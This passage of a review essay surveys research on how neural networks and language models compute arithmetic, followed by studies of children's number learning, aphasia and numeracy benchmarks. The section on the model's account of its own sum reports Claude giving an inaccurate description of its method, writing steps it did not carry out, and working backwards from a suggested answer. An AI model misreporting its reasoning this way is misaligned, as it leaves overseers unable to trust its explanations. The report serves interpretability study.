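where $g_1$ and $g_2$ each convert one input, and *h* converts the sum into the answer. For multiplication, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the logarithm and *h* turns a logarithm back into a number. For $(a+b)^2$ only *h* has any work to do. Networks in their experiments generalised on operations of this form and failed after slight changes to the formula. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because Furuta and colleagues got networks to generalise on $a^2+ab+b^2$ when they trained on 80% of the table, whereas 30% was enough for $(a+b)^2$.

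The failures come from training, not from a limit on what networks can represent. Doshi and colleagues joined hand-built networks for multiplication and addition, and the combined network got every answer right for polynomials that networks trained in the ordinary way had not learned.

### A new symbol or a new modulus

Suppose someone adds a new token, Q, as another name for 5 modulo 7, and gives the network the equation 3 × Q = 1. A person with the table of logarithms can work out Q's logarithm from this equation. The logarithm of 3 is 1 and that of 1 is 0, so the logarithm of Q must be 5. The trained network has no entry for Q and cannot derive one from a single equation, so it would need more training.

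That is a limit of this kind of training, not of transformers. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences of worked equations whose tokens changed meaning from one sequence to the next. The network therefore couldn't rely on a fixed meaning for each token and had to infer it from the other equations in the sequence. It reached almost perfect accuracy, even on algebraic structures absent from its training. Todd and colleagues found that it used rules about symbols. It copied the answer from an equation with the same two tokens in the opposite order, recognised the element that leaves others unchanged, and ruled out answers that could not belong to the structure.

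A new modulus is harder because the logarithms change completely. The base-3 logarithm of 2 is 2 modulo 7 but 3 modulo 5. The shared procedure would still apply, but the network would have to relearn every entry in the table.

People don't have this problem, because they multiply in the ordinary way and take the remainder, which works for any modulus and needs no logarithms. Nguyen's network can't use that method, because in the network 4 and 5 are arbitrary tokens and there is no 20 to divide by 7. The network's method also wouldn't work for very large moduli, because a table with an entry for each number would be impossibly long, and nobody knows a fast general way to calculate discrete logarithms on an ordinary computer. The Diffie–Hellman method for exchanging secret keys depends on that difficulty.

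Modular exponentiation, the operation used in that method, raises *a* to the power *b* and takes the remainder. Logarithms turn this into multiplication, since the logarithm of $a^b$ is *b* times the logarithm of *a*. For $4^5$ modulo 7, the logarithm of 4 is 4, and 4 times 5 is 20, which is 2 modulo 6. The number whose logarithm is 2 is also 2, so the answer is 2. Nguyen reports a two-layer transformer that got every answer right modulo 41, but had not found out how it did so.

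Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, included the modulus in each question. Their transformer received *a* and *b* of up to a million, written in blocks of three digits, and a modulus from 1 to 100. It answered only 13% of the test questions correctly when trained on numbers drawn evenly from the whole range, but 80% when the training examples included more small numbers.

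The network learned the moduli in groups. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, its accuracy rose from about 20% to 100% for 23, 46, 69 and 92 together, which are the multiples of 23 up to 100. A shared step makes sense, because someone who knows the answer modulo 23 needs only to know whether it is odd or even to find it modulo 46. If the network had learned a separate table for each modulus, its accuracy on all four would probably not have risen at the same time. Yet Africa and colleagues found no clear arrangement of the numbers in the embedding. They coloured the tokens by size, prime factors and several other properties, but not by discrete logarithm, and with a hundred moduli each number would have many different logarithms anyway. The work on multiplication shows that a pattern can be hard to see until the numbers are put in the right order, so the embedding may have one that they did not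 find.

At an earlier stage, the same network answered 19 to all 10,012 sampled questions whose correct answer was 91, which looks like a default guess. The test used moduli from the same range as the training examples, so it did not show whether the network can handle a modulus that was not in its training examples.

### What the products leave open

Even if a network gets every product right, the products alone do not determine which symbol is 3. Modulo 7, swapping 2 with 4 and 3 with 5 throughout, while leaving 1 and 6 alone, keeps all 36 products of nonzero numbers correct. For example, 4 × 5 = 6 becomes 2 × 3 = 6, and 3 × 3 = 2 becomes 5 × 5 = 4. Mathematicians call such a relabelling an automorphism.

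The swap multiplies every logarithm by 5, modulo 6. This exchanges 1 with 5 and 2 with 4, and leaves 0 and 3 unchanged. Multiplying all the logarithms by the same factor preserves their sums, so it also preserves the products, provided that no two numbers end up with the same logarithm. This requires a factor that has no divisor in common with 6 except 1. The only such factors modulo 6 are 5 and 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing.

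Modulo 113, the factor must have no divisor in common with 112, which is 16 × 7. There are

$$112\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac67=48$$

such factors, so there are 48 relabellings, counting the one that leaves everything alone. Some symbols keep their identity under all of them. The number 1 is the only one that leaves others unchanged when it multiplies them, and 112 is the only other number whose square is 1. The two square roots of 112, which are 15 and 98, can change places only with each other. But the symbol for 3 could stand for any of 48 numbers, and no product would ever reveal which.

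The same freedom exists in describing the network. Nguyen chose 3 as the base and reported frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56. With 47 as the base, the same weights have frequencies 1, 24, 50 and 56. There are 48 usable bases, one for each relabelling, and nothing in the network makes 3 a better choice than the others.

Addition removes the ambiguity, because only the relabelling that changes nothing preserves both addition and multiplication. Sums alone don't determine which symbol is 1, but multiplication does, since multiplying by 1 leaves every number unchanged. A relabelling that preserves both operations must therefore keep 1 fixed. It must then also keep 1 + 1 = 2 fixed, then 2 + 1 = 3, and so on up to 112.

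For a structuralist, who holds that numbers are places in a pattern of relations, a network trained only on products has learned a real structure, but nothing in that structure determines which place is 3. A network that learns both addition and multiplication has enough information to determine this. Furuta and colleagues trained transformers on addition, subtraction and multiplication together. The transformers learned all three, though they needed a larger share of each table than a network trained on a single operation. Their embeddings showed both the few strong frequencies typical of addition and the even spread typical of multiplication, so each token seems to have had one position for adding and another for multiplying.

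Ordinary whole numbers behave similarly. If 2 and 3 are swapped in the prime factors of every number, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 becomes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. Every true multiplication equation stays true under this swap. For example, 2 × 6 = 12 becomes 3 × 6 = 18. But 1 + 1 = 2 becomes 1 + 1 = 3, which is false, so a learner whose text contains both sums and products can rule out the swap.

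## Whether large language models calculate or recall

Unlike the networks that learned clock arithmetic, large language models are trained on text such as invoices, textbooks and novels, where sums are scattered among other words that the model must also predict. This training could give a model a procedure for adding, or a huge stock of memorized sums and phrases.

### The pattern-matching view

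Some critics think that language models only match patterns. A more careful version of this view is that a model answers by piecing together fragments of similar training text, not that it stores every sum whole. If so, its accuracy should depend on things that don't affect the arithmetic, such as how common the numbers are or the wording of the question. Its accuracy should also collapse once a problem needs more steps than the fragments cover. Researchers have reported all of these effects.

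In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues studied models whose training text was public, so they could count how often each number occurred in it. The models did better on arithmetic problems with numbers that were common in that text. In some tests, accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers was over 70 percentage points higher than on the rarest tenth.

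Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and that accuracy fell sharply with longer numbers. They concluded that models match parts of a calculation to parts that appeared in their training data. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the numbers in school word problems or added irrelevant remarks. Suppose Ann picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's apples are small. She still has 70 apples, but models tended to subtract the five. Such remarks lowered accuracy by as much as 65%.

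Newer models have replaced all the ones in these studies, so it is uncertain how far the results still hold. The leading developers don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't repeat the count of common and rare numbers. Some recent commercial models multiply long numbers correctly, but *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) points out that they may be using a calculator program. Ni reports that the best models now exceed 95% on GSM8K, the collection of word problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues altered. Ni still describes state-of-the-art models as extremely sensitive to wording, but cites as evidence the 2024 study, which tested older models.

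More recent evidence of the same kind comes from smaller models. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama-3 models the same 2,520 multiplications as equations, Python code and word problems. The largest model, with eight billion weights, got 75% right when they were written as equations, 97% as code and 65% as word problems. The smallest got 21% right as equations and 73% as code.

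These weaknesses are the best evidence for the pattern-matching view, but a model that calculates could show all of them. A network that multiplies using logarithms, for example, needs a learned entry for each number. If 67 was rare in training, its entry may be wrong, and the network will then get products of 67 wrong even though its procedure is sound. An irrelevant remark about small apples can lead a model to choose the wrong operation before it does any arithmetic. Test scores alone can't distinguish these errors from pattern matching, so researchers have studied the models' internal computations.

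### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined four models, chiefly Llama-3-8B. They gave the model problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token, and kept those it answered correctly. They then reran each problem, replacing one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They counted the component as contributing to the answer if this made 38, the answer to the second problem, more probable and 158, the answer to the first, less probable.

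A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text. The later layers produce the answer there, and about 200 neurons in each, or 1.5%, are enough for nearly normal performance. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, when it falls within some interval, or when the two numbers are equal. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

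Loose rules can give an exact answer if there are enough of them. For 226 − 68, the rule for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. Suppose another neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both rules. If a third neuron raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 fits all three. In the model, many more neurons each add a little to the scores, and the model outputs the number with the highest total.

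Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types and then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems that the type should help with, and fell less on other problems. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a given problem brought accuracy close to zero.

These experiments only loosely predict which problems the model will do worse on. The researchers chose the categories by looking at the neurons, and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped with a pattern by 60%. They had less success explaining the model's mistakes. Problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, although those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

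The rules also develop differently from the procedure for clock addition. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia saved at many stages of its training and found that it built up its rules gradually. They found no sign that its accuracy had come from another method earlier in training. The networks that learned clock addition, by contrast, first memorised answers and later switched to a general procedure.

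Naganna and colleagues asked whether models keep separate rules for equations, code and word problems. They ranked the neurons by importance for each format and picked out those that were important in all three. Removing these shared neurons made the answers much worse in every format, while removing an equal number at random had little effect. The model therefore relies on largely the same neurons in all three formats. But only 31% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same categories in every format, so a neuron's role can vary with how the problem is written.

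Naganna and colleagues also took problems that the model got right in one format but wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the correct run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. They infer that the failed runs used the right neurons in the wrong state. But these neurons lie in the layers where the answer forms, so the transfer may instead have copied the answer across. The removal experiment is better evidence that the formats share a mechanism.

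### Numbers on a helix

Ordinary addition has no modulus, but decimal numerals have repeating patterns: the last digit cycles every ten numbers, and odd and even numbers alternate. A model can therefore use sine waves for part of the calculation, as the networks that learned clock addition did.

Tianyi Zhou and colleagues argued in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) that models combine low-frequency waves, which give the approximate size of the answer, with high-frequency waves, which give properties such as whether it is odd or even. Networks they trained from scratch on addition used only the low-frequency waves and were less accurate. Starting such a network with embeddings from a language model restored its performance, so the language model had apparently learned something useful from ordinary text about how numbers repeat. Nikankin and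 colleagues object that Zhou's group had given its models extra training on arithmetic, and that the waves are only part of a larger mechanism.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied models without such extra training. They describe the representation of a number *a* as a helix, a curve that circles round while it climbs. It needs nine values:

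$$a,\qquad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ and }\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\quad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

The plain *a* term gives the helix's height, which represents the size of the number. The circle with period 10 gives the number's last digit, and the one with period 100 gives its last two. In the model studied most closely, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for *a* + *b* from those for *a* and *b*, and layers 19 to 27 use it to produce the answer. At some layers, the helix's nine values described the model's internal state better than a general statistical summary with 27 values.

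Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add with the clock procedure, which combines angles. The good fit of the helix is strong evidence that the models represent the sum that way, but a different procedure could produce the same representation.

The helix and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 8 follows a pattern with period 10, and one that responds to results from 150 to 180 responds to size. Researchers still dispute whether these parts form one coherent procedure or an unordered collection of rules. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says a unified account of how language models do arithmetic "remains open".

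### Adding 36 and 59

The clearest worked example comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its researchers followed Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two paths that run in parallel, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit:

1. On the path for size, one part of the model responds to adding something near 36 to something near 60. It activates another part that stands for a total of about 92.
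2. On the path for the last digit, the model combines a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9, which gives an answer ending in 5.
3. The numbers ending in 5 around there are 85, 95 and 105. The nearest to 92 is 95, which is only 3 away, whereas 85 is 7 away.

The model never has to carry a 1, because its estimate of the sum's size determines the tens digit. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. If it were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be ten too low.

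The path for the last digit contains a small table. There are 100 ordered pairs of last digits, compared with 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100. The model uses the entry for 6 and 9 for 36 + 59, 16 + 89 and many other sums, including some that are not written as sums. For instance, the researchers found this entry active when the model predicted the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the model worked out the last digit of the year from the volume number and the year the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which a stored answer to "36 + 59" could not explain.

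Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. The model may also do some carrying that the researchers could not see.

### The model's account of its own sum

When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it replies that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but it does not match the computation the researchers found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the addition itself without such guidance, so nothing in its training made the two agree.

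A model can calculate an answer and still explain its method wrongly. Asking a model how it calculates is therefore unreliable, and a fluent description of carrying digits is poor evidence that the model carries them.

The working that a model writes before its answer can also be misleading. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that Claude did compute the square root of 64 along the way, as it had written. But when a problem required the cosine of a large number, its written steps described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of in the model. If the prompt suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to write steps that would lead there.

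### Carrying in long sums

Nikankin and colleagues studied models that treat a number such as 226 as one token, and they warned that models with a token for each digit might work differently. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined one of these digit-by-digit models, Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. There are too many such sums for a model to memorize, yet Qwen3-4B got 86% of the digits right without writing out any steps.

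People work through a long sum from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it must work out beforehand what the columns to the right will contribute. In 123 + 392 + 136, the parts to the right of the hundreds column are 23, 92 and 36. They add up to 151, so 1 is carried into the hundreds column. That column's own digits add up to 5, so the first digit of the answer, 651, is 6.

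Wen and colleagues propose that the model gets the column right almost every time but has only an imprecise estimate of the figure that determines the carry. Mistakes should then occur mainly when that figure is close to a whole number. They put the typical error at 0.05. If the true figure is 1.02, the estimate falls below 1 about 34% of the time, and the digit comes out one too low. If the true figure is 1.51, this practically never happens.

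The model's mistakes fit this pattern. Most were off by one, and they clustered where the figure was near a whole number and were rare halfway between. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the column sum and the carry from the model's internal activity. Digits calculated from these two readings were correct 87% of the time. The carry reading caused more of the errors, since replacing it with the true carry raised accuracy to 96%, while replacing the column sum reading with the true sum raised it only to 90.5%.

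In another experiment, researchers shifted the model's internal state along the line between "carry 1" and "carry 2". This changed the digit the model wrote, and a smaller shift was enough when the state was already near the boundary between the two.

This account predicts which sums the model will get wrong and in which direction, so it has passed a stricter test than the bag of heuristics has. But it covers only part of the computation, because Wen and colleagues concentrated on the last layer and did not identify which components produce the estimate.

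Qwen's method resembles the one Anthropic found in Claude. Both models handle single digits almost exactly and combine the result with a rough estimate of size. Both methods also lead to mistakes in which one digit is off by 1. A model that recalled sums from memory would not be expected to make this mistake more often when the digits to the right add up to nearly a round number.

### Why long multiplication is hard to learn

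In multiplication, every digit of one number meets every digit of the other. Two four-digit numbers give 16 small products, and most digits of the answer depend on many of them. Here is 8331 × 5015, working from the right:

| Digit of the answer | Products that belong to it | Total with carry | Write | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1×5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2nd | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 3rd | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 18 + 1 = 19 | 9 | 1 |
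| 4th | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 48 + 1 = 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 5th | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 23 + 4 = 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 6th | 3×5 + 8×0 | 15 + 2 = 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 7th | 8×5 | 40 + 1 = 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 8th | none | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer is 41,779,965. The fifth digit from the right depends on three digit products directly and on ten more through the carry. A network that leaves out any one of them will often get the digit wrong.

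Bai and colleagues trained small transformers on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, about 0.1% of all such products. They wrote the numbers backwards, so that the network began with the units. A two-layer network that saw only questions and answers got about 1% of the products right. It got 81% of the individual digits right, because it quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the four in the middle. A twelve-layer network did no better. Bai and colleagues report that a model with two billion weights reached 95% in earlier work, so a large enough increase in size may help.

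After a different course of training, the same two-layer network got all 1,000 held-out products right without writing any steps. At first, each training example included the working, with its partial products and running totals. The researchers then deleted a little more of the working in each round until only the question and the answer remained.

They looked inside the networks and found that the successful one's first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions in the text. Its second layer then collects the results needed for the digit it is about to write. The other network had not learned these connections. The researchers then trained a network without any written working, but with the extra task of predicting the running total for each digit, and it got 99% of the products right.

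A two-layer transformer can represent long multiplication, but ordinary training doesn't find the method, probably because partial progress barely improves the network's predictions. A network that tracks eight of the ten products it needs for a digit still predicts that digit poorly, so the training signal does little to make it track the other two.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication does not need connections between distant digits, and that the difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 adjustable numbers is enough. This is a good reason not to attribute the failure to multiplication itself. But laying out the grid solves part of the problem, because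 it shows which products belong together. A language model has to discover this from numbers given in a line of text.

### What written steps and calculators change

When a model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result again later. If it multiplies 8331 by 5015 in written steps, it needs only single-digit products and short sums, which even an approximate internal method can usually manage. Without those steps, it would have to combine thirteen products at once to produce one of the digits.

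But mistakes accumulate. If a calculation takes 30 steps and each is right 99% of the time, the whole calculation is right only about 74% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 97%. Training can also give feedback on each step, not just the final answer. Ni cites two studies in which this made models' arithmetic substantially more reliable.

Written working also changes what the model has to know. To do long multiplication in writing, it must know the order of the steps and follow it, and textbooks describe that order in words. The same text that taught Claude to give a false account of its mental addition can therefore teach a model a method that works, provided the model carries out the steps it writes. The invented cosine calculation shows that a model may write steps it has not carried out.

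A language model that uses a calculator does not do the arithmetic itself. It writes an expression such as `8331*5015`, a separate program computes it, and the result appears in the text. A correct product then shows that the model chose the right operation and copied the numbers correctly, but not that it can multiply. What a commercial system's success shows about language models therefore depends on whether the system had a calculator.

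### Between a table and an algorithm

The mechanisms researchers have found apply to many calculations, unlike a lookup table, which has a separate entry for each. For example, a single neuron can help with every subtraction whose result is from 150 to 180, and there are about 26,000 of these using numbers up to 1,000. This is evidence against the strongest form of the pattern-matching view, that a model is just a record of which words follow which.

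Nikankin and colleagues place their bag of heuristics "somewhere in the middle" between a robust algorithm and memorisation. The heuristics are shared across many questions, but the model has memorised each one, and each applies only to certain numbers. They are not fully reliable even for those numbers, because a neuron that should respond to every even number may miss some.

A method can use memorised facts and still be an algorithm. People who add in columns also rely on a memorised table of single-digit sums. The school method is an algorithm because its rule for carrying is the same in every column and works for numbers of any length. Qwen's method comes closer to this than Llama's, since it adds each column and then adjusts for a carry. But it estimates the carry instead of computing it exactly, so its answers become unreliable in cases that are no harder than any other for the school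 method.

The networks that learned to multiply from gradually shortened worked solutions come closer still to calculating, at least for four-digit numbers. They show that, with suitable training, a transformer can learn an exact procedure for ordinary arithmetic and run it without writing anything down. The language models in these studies, trained to predict the next token in ordinary text, seem to have learned something less exact, perhaps because approximate rules already reduce the prediction error on most of the short sums that people write.

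All these models are small or several years old, and outsiders can't inspect the largest current ones in the same way. The most informative test of a newer model would be to give it sums much longer than any in its training text, without written steps or a calculator. If it still carried correctly, even where the digits to the right add up to almost exactly a round number, it would have learned the school method's rule rather than an approximation.

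## Tests that separate number knowledge from skill with numerals

A model might carry correctly in every sum and still understand "seven apples" no better than a calculator does. Young children raise a similar question because they can recite numbers long before they can use them, and psychologists have designed tests that distinguish the two abilities.

### Asking a child for four things

In the Give-N task, an experimenter asks a child to hand over a certain number of objects from a pile. The psychologist Karen Wynn used it in studies published in 1990 and 1992. Her two-and-a-half-year-olds first counted some objects aloud. As Condry and Spelke (2008) describe, most of them then handed over one object when asked for one. When asked for two, three or more, they gave a handful whose size was unrelated to the request, even though they had just used the same number words to count.

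Children improve in a regular order. A "one"-knower gives one object correctly and grabs a handful for any other number. The child then learns "two", "three" and sometimes "four", one word at a time, and after that can give any number they can count to. Psychologists take this as the sign that the child has grasped the cardinality principle. Sarnecka, Goldman and Slusser (2015) report that researchers have found these levels in speakers of Japanese and Mandarin as well as English. Wynn estimated that the process takes about a year, but Rousselle and Vossius (2021), in *Acquiring the Cardinal Knowledge of Number Words*, found that it took much longer.

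Before this change, being able to count doesn't help. Sarnecka and colleagues report that even when experimenters tell children that Kermit wanted a different number of apples and ask them to fix it, the children don't use counting to solve the problem.

Asking "How many?" after a count can overestimate what a child understands, because the child can answer correctly by repeating the last number word. Le Corre and colleagues (2006), in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*, call this a "last word rule", because some children give the last word even when they have skipped objects or said the numbers in the wrong order. Sarnecka and Carey (2008) tested 73 children aged two to four and found that many who failed Give-N knew that the last word answers "How many?". Only those who could give every number tested understood that adding one object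 means moving to the next number word.

A language model could easily learn the last-word rule from text, because it links one string to another. Give-N is harder to pass with such a rule, because the child has to produce the collection and decide when to stop.

Syrett, Musolino and Gelman (2012) summarise evidence that children who fail Give-N go through a period when they seem to know that each number word names one exact quantity, but not which one. A network trained only on modular multiplication is in a similar position, because the products don't determine which symbol stands for 3.

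### How children might learn the principle

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey thinks that children first learn the count list as a string of meaningless placeholders. They learn what "one", "two" and "three" mean separately, by hearing the words used for groups small enough to take in without counting. They then notice that each of these words means one more object than the word before it, and infer that the same holds for the rest of the list, so that "five" means one more than "four". Sarnecka and Wright (2011) call this process conceptual-role bootstrapping, since a word's place in the list supplies much of its meaning.

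*Numerical morphology supports early number word learning* argues that children can learn "one" to "four" only by hearing people use them for sets of those sizes. A child would then need something like the octopus's short lesson on land. Grammar may also help. Paul Bloom and Wynn proposed in 1997 that children use the sentences around number words to work out that these words name exact quantities. But Wellwood and colleagues (2012) point out that a new word in "the gleeb cows" could equally describe the cows' colour, texture or size.

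Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected in 2006 that the inference Carey attributes to children fits a list that eventually returns to its start, like the hours on a clock, as well as it fits the ordinary numbers. Le Corre and Carey (2007) concede that a finite count list represents only finitely many numbers, so the child must still extend it.

Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel think that evolution gave people the idea of number, and that children only have to learn the words for it. In *Number and language*, Gelman and Butterworth (2005) likewise deny that learning to count turns a limited ability to track small groups into a true concept of number. Defenders of innate counting principles argue that Give-N is so demanding that it hides what children know. To test this, Le Corre and colleagues gave the same children both easy and hard counting tasks. With a few exceptions,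 those who failed the hard ones failed the easy ones too. This is good evidence that children who fail lack the knowledge being tested, but it doesn't show that Carey is right about how they gain it.

In *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, Spelke (2017) rejects both sides' assumption that counting is central. She suggests that children discover the natural numbers by learning a language, especially its nouns, number words and the rules for combining them into phrases such as "three red cups".

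The dispute affects how far findings about children apply to models. If children are born with the principles of counting, their success after a few lessons doesn't show that those lessons would be enough for a learner that starts with random weights.

### Calculating without grammar

Brain damage can separate abilities that normally develop together. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) studied three men in their fifties whose grammar was severely impaired by extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The men matched sentences such as "The man killed the lion" to one of two pictures, which differed in who killed whom. On spoken sentences they scored 49, 32 and 38 out of 100, where guessing would give about 50.

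Subtraction also depends on order, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers. On 40 such problems, the men scored 40, 35 and 37. They also solved expressions such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2), where working from left to right gives 24 instead of 6. They got 45, 52 and 43 of 64 right, and only seven of their errors in total came from ignoring the brackets. Another task was to write a number between two others, such as 1 and 2, then a bigger one still below the upper limit, and so on. In one such series, one of the men wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995.

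These results are strong evidence that an adult can calculate without the grammar needed to understand sentences. Number words don't seem to be essential either. One man could label only 14% of small collections with a written word, but all of them with the correct digit. Scientific American's *Math without Words* reports that the men could not solve even "seven minus two" when it was written in words, although Varley and colleagues say that the men could convert such problems into digits first.

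The men had kept their knowledge of quantity. When shown a number up to 20 in digits, all three counted out the right number of counters every time, so in effect they passed Give-N. Their case therefore separates arithmetic from grammar, but it doesn't separate skill with numerals from knowledge of numbers.

Patients with logopenic aphasia, a form of dementia that affects language, come closer to showing that separation. The review *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2026) describes a study that compared 14 such patients with 28 healthy people. The patients' calculation had suffered most, but they could still recognise numbers and tell which of two was larger relatively well. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in the young children, who know number words but not the quantities they stand for.

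The cases of Varley's three men show that arithmetic can survive the loss of grammar, but not that it usually does. In *Evaluation of the SWAN Game-Based Approach to Re-Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* (2026), number skills varied widely among people with aphasia, and two patients with Broca's aphasia, which mainly affects speech production and grammar, had severe difficulty with tasks such as counting and writing numbers.

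The study also doesn't show how people learn arithmetic. All three men had learned it decades before their injuries, and one had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training. Varley and colleagues accept that children may need number words, or even grammar, to develop an ability that can later work without them. The finding doesn't count against learning from text either, because the men relied on digits, brackets and operation signs, all of which appear in the text that language models train on.

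### Comparing numbers and matching "3" with "three"

Tests of language models usually use only symbols. Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*, gave 49 openly available models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first made the second true, made it false or left it undecided. For example, if the first sentence says that Willy has 1,400 crayons and Lucy has 290, then "Lucy has more crayons than Willy" is false. Other pairs tested sums, or whether the models recognised that "16 shirts" and "sixteen shirts" mean the same.

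The accuracy of four of the models shows how little one skill predicts another:

| | Sums in words | Who has more? | "16" and "sixteen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on this type of question | 45.1% | 79.5% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.1% | 70.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B, general version | 48.1% | 56.1% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B, mathematical version | 56.7% | 53.5% | 92.2% |

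Always answering "true" would score about 42% on the sums and 50% on the other two tests. Against these baselines, DeBERTa-v3 compares numbers fairly well but can hardly do the sums. The mathematical version of DeepSeek does better than the general one on sums, but neither is much better than chance at identifying who has more. If a child could add but not tell which of two numbers was larger, we would doubt that they understood the sums.

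The question format may explain the models' errors. Many wrong answers came from pairs in which the right answer was "undecided". For example, if Rasik walked less than 80 metres, he may or may not have walked less than 20. Someone can know that 20 is less than 80 and still misjudge this. DeBERTa-v3 had been trained on this type of question, while extra training on mathematics may have made other models worse at following unusual instructions. The large models had between 1.5 and 12 billion weights, small by current standards, and received no worked examples. The results show that training on mathematics doesn't automatically improve other number skills, but they don't show how well today's leading models compare numbers.

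These questions can all be answered without connecting numerals to anything outside text. Knowing the order of the numerals is enough to work out who has more crayons, and a list pairing numerals with number words is enough to check whether "16" matches "sixteen".

### Numerals with hidden operations

Number words often contain arithmetic that nobody writes down. In English, "twenty-nine" means 20 + 9, but "five hundred" means 5 × 100. Bengali forms 29 as 30 − 1, and Birom, a Nigerian language, forms it as 2 × 12 + 5. In competitions called linguistics olympiads, school pupils have to work out an unfamiliar language's number system from a few such numerals.

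Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, rewrote ten of these puzzles, each from a different language, replacing the real words with letters or invented ones. One version put the parts of a numeral side by side, as in "A B". Another showed the operation with a sign, as in "A + B". OpenAI's o1-mini solved nearly all the puzzles when they included the familiar signs, but was unreliable without them. An unfamiliar sign for addition helped much less than "+".

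GPT-4 and o1-mini struggled when they had to discover that two adjacent symbols stood for a sum or a product and then combine several of them. A strange base or word order was not the cause, since both models solved all the simple puzzles in which Bhattacharya and colleagues changed one such feature at a time. Telling o1-mini which language a puzzle came from improved its score on the version without signs, probably because it could then draw on what it had read about that language.

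The models failed to find relations among symbols, so connecting the symbols to objects would not obviously help. The result also doesn't show that models understand numbers less well than people do, because Bhattacharya and colleagues did not test people on their altered puzzles and accept that the average person might not solve them. Much stronger models have since replaced both reasoning models they used, so the result may no longer hold for the best systems.

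### A network that has never used zero

In *Nothing from Something* (June 2026), Zeng, Griffiths and Lake asked whether a network that had learned arithmetic without zero could extend it to zero. They trained networks on 10,000 problems such as 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, with only the digits 1 to 9 in the questions. The token "0" appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10 or 20. They then tested the networks on problems including 3 − 3 = 0 and 2 + 6 + 0 = 8.

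Some networks the size of GPT-2 were first trained on ordinary English. For one, Zeng and colleagues converted most numerals into words and removed texts containing mathematical signs, so that it could not have seen any written sums. None of the networks generalised to zero, with or without this earlier training. Two open models with a billion weights also failed when the researchers gave them new tokens for the digits and signs.

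A few examples made a large difference. When 64 of the 10,000 problems contained zero, the network that had trained on the filtered English got over 60% of the test right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer examples than a network that started from random weights.

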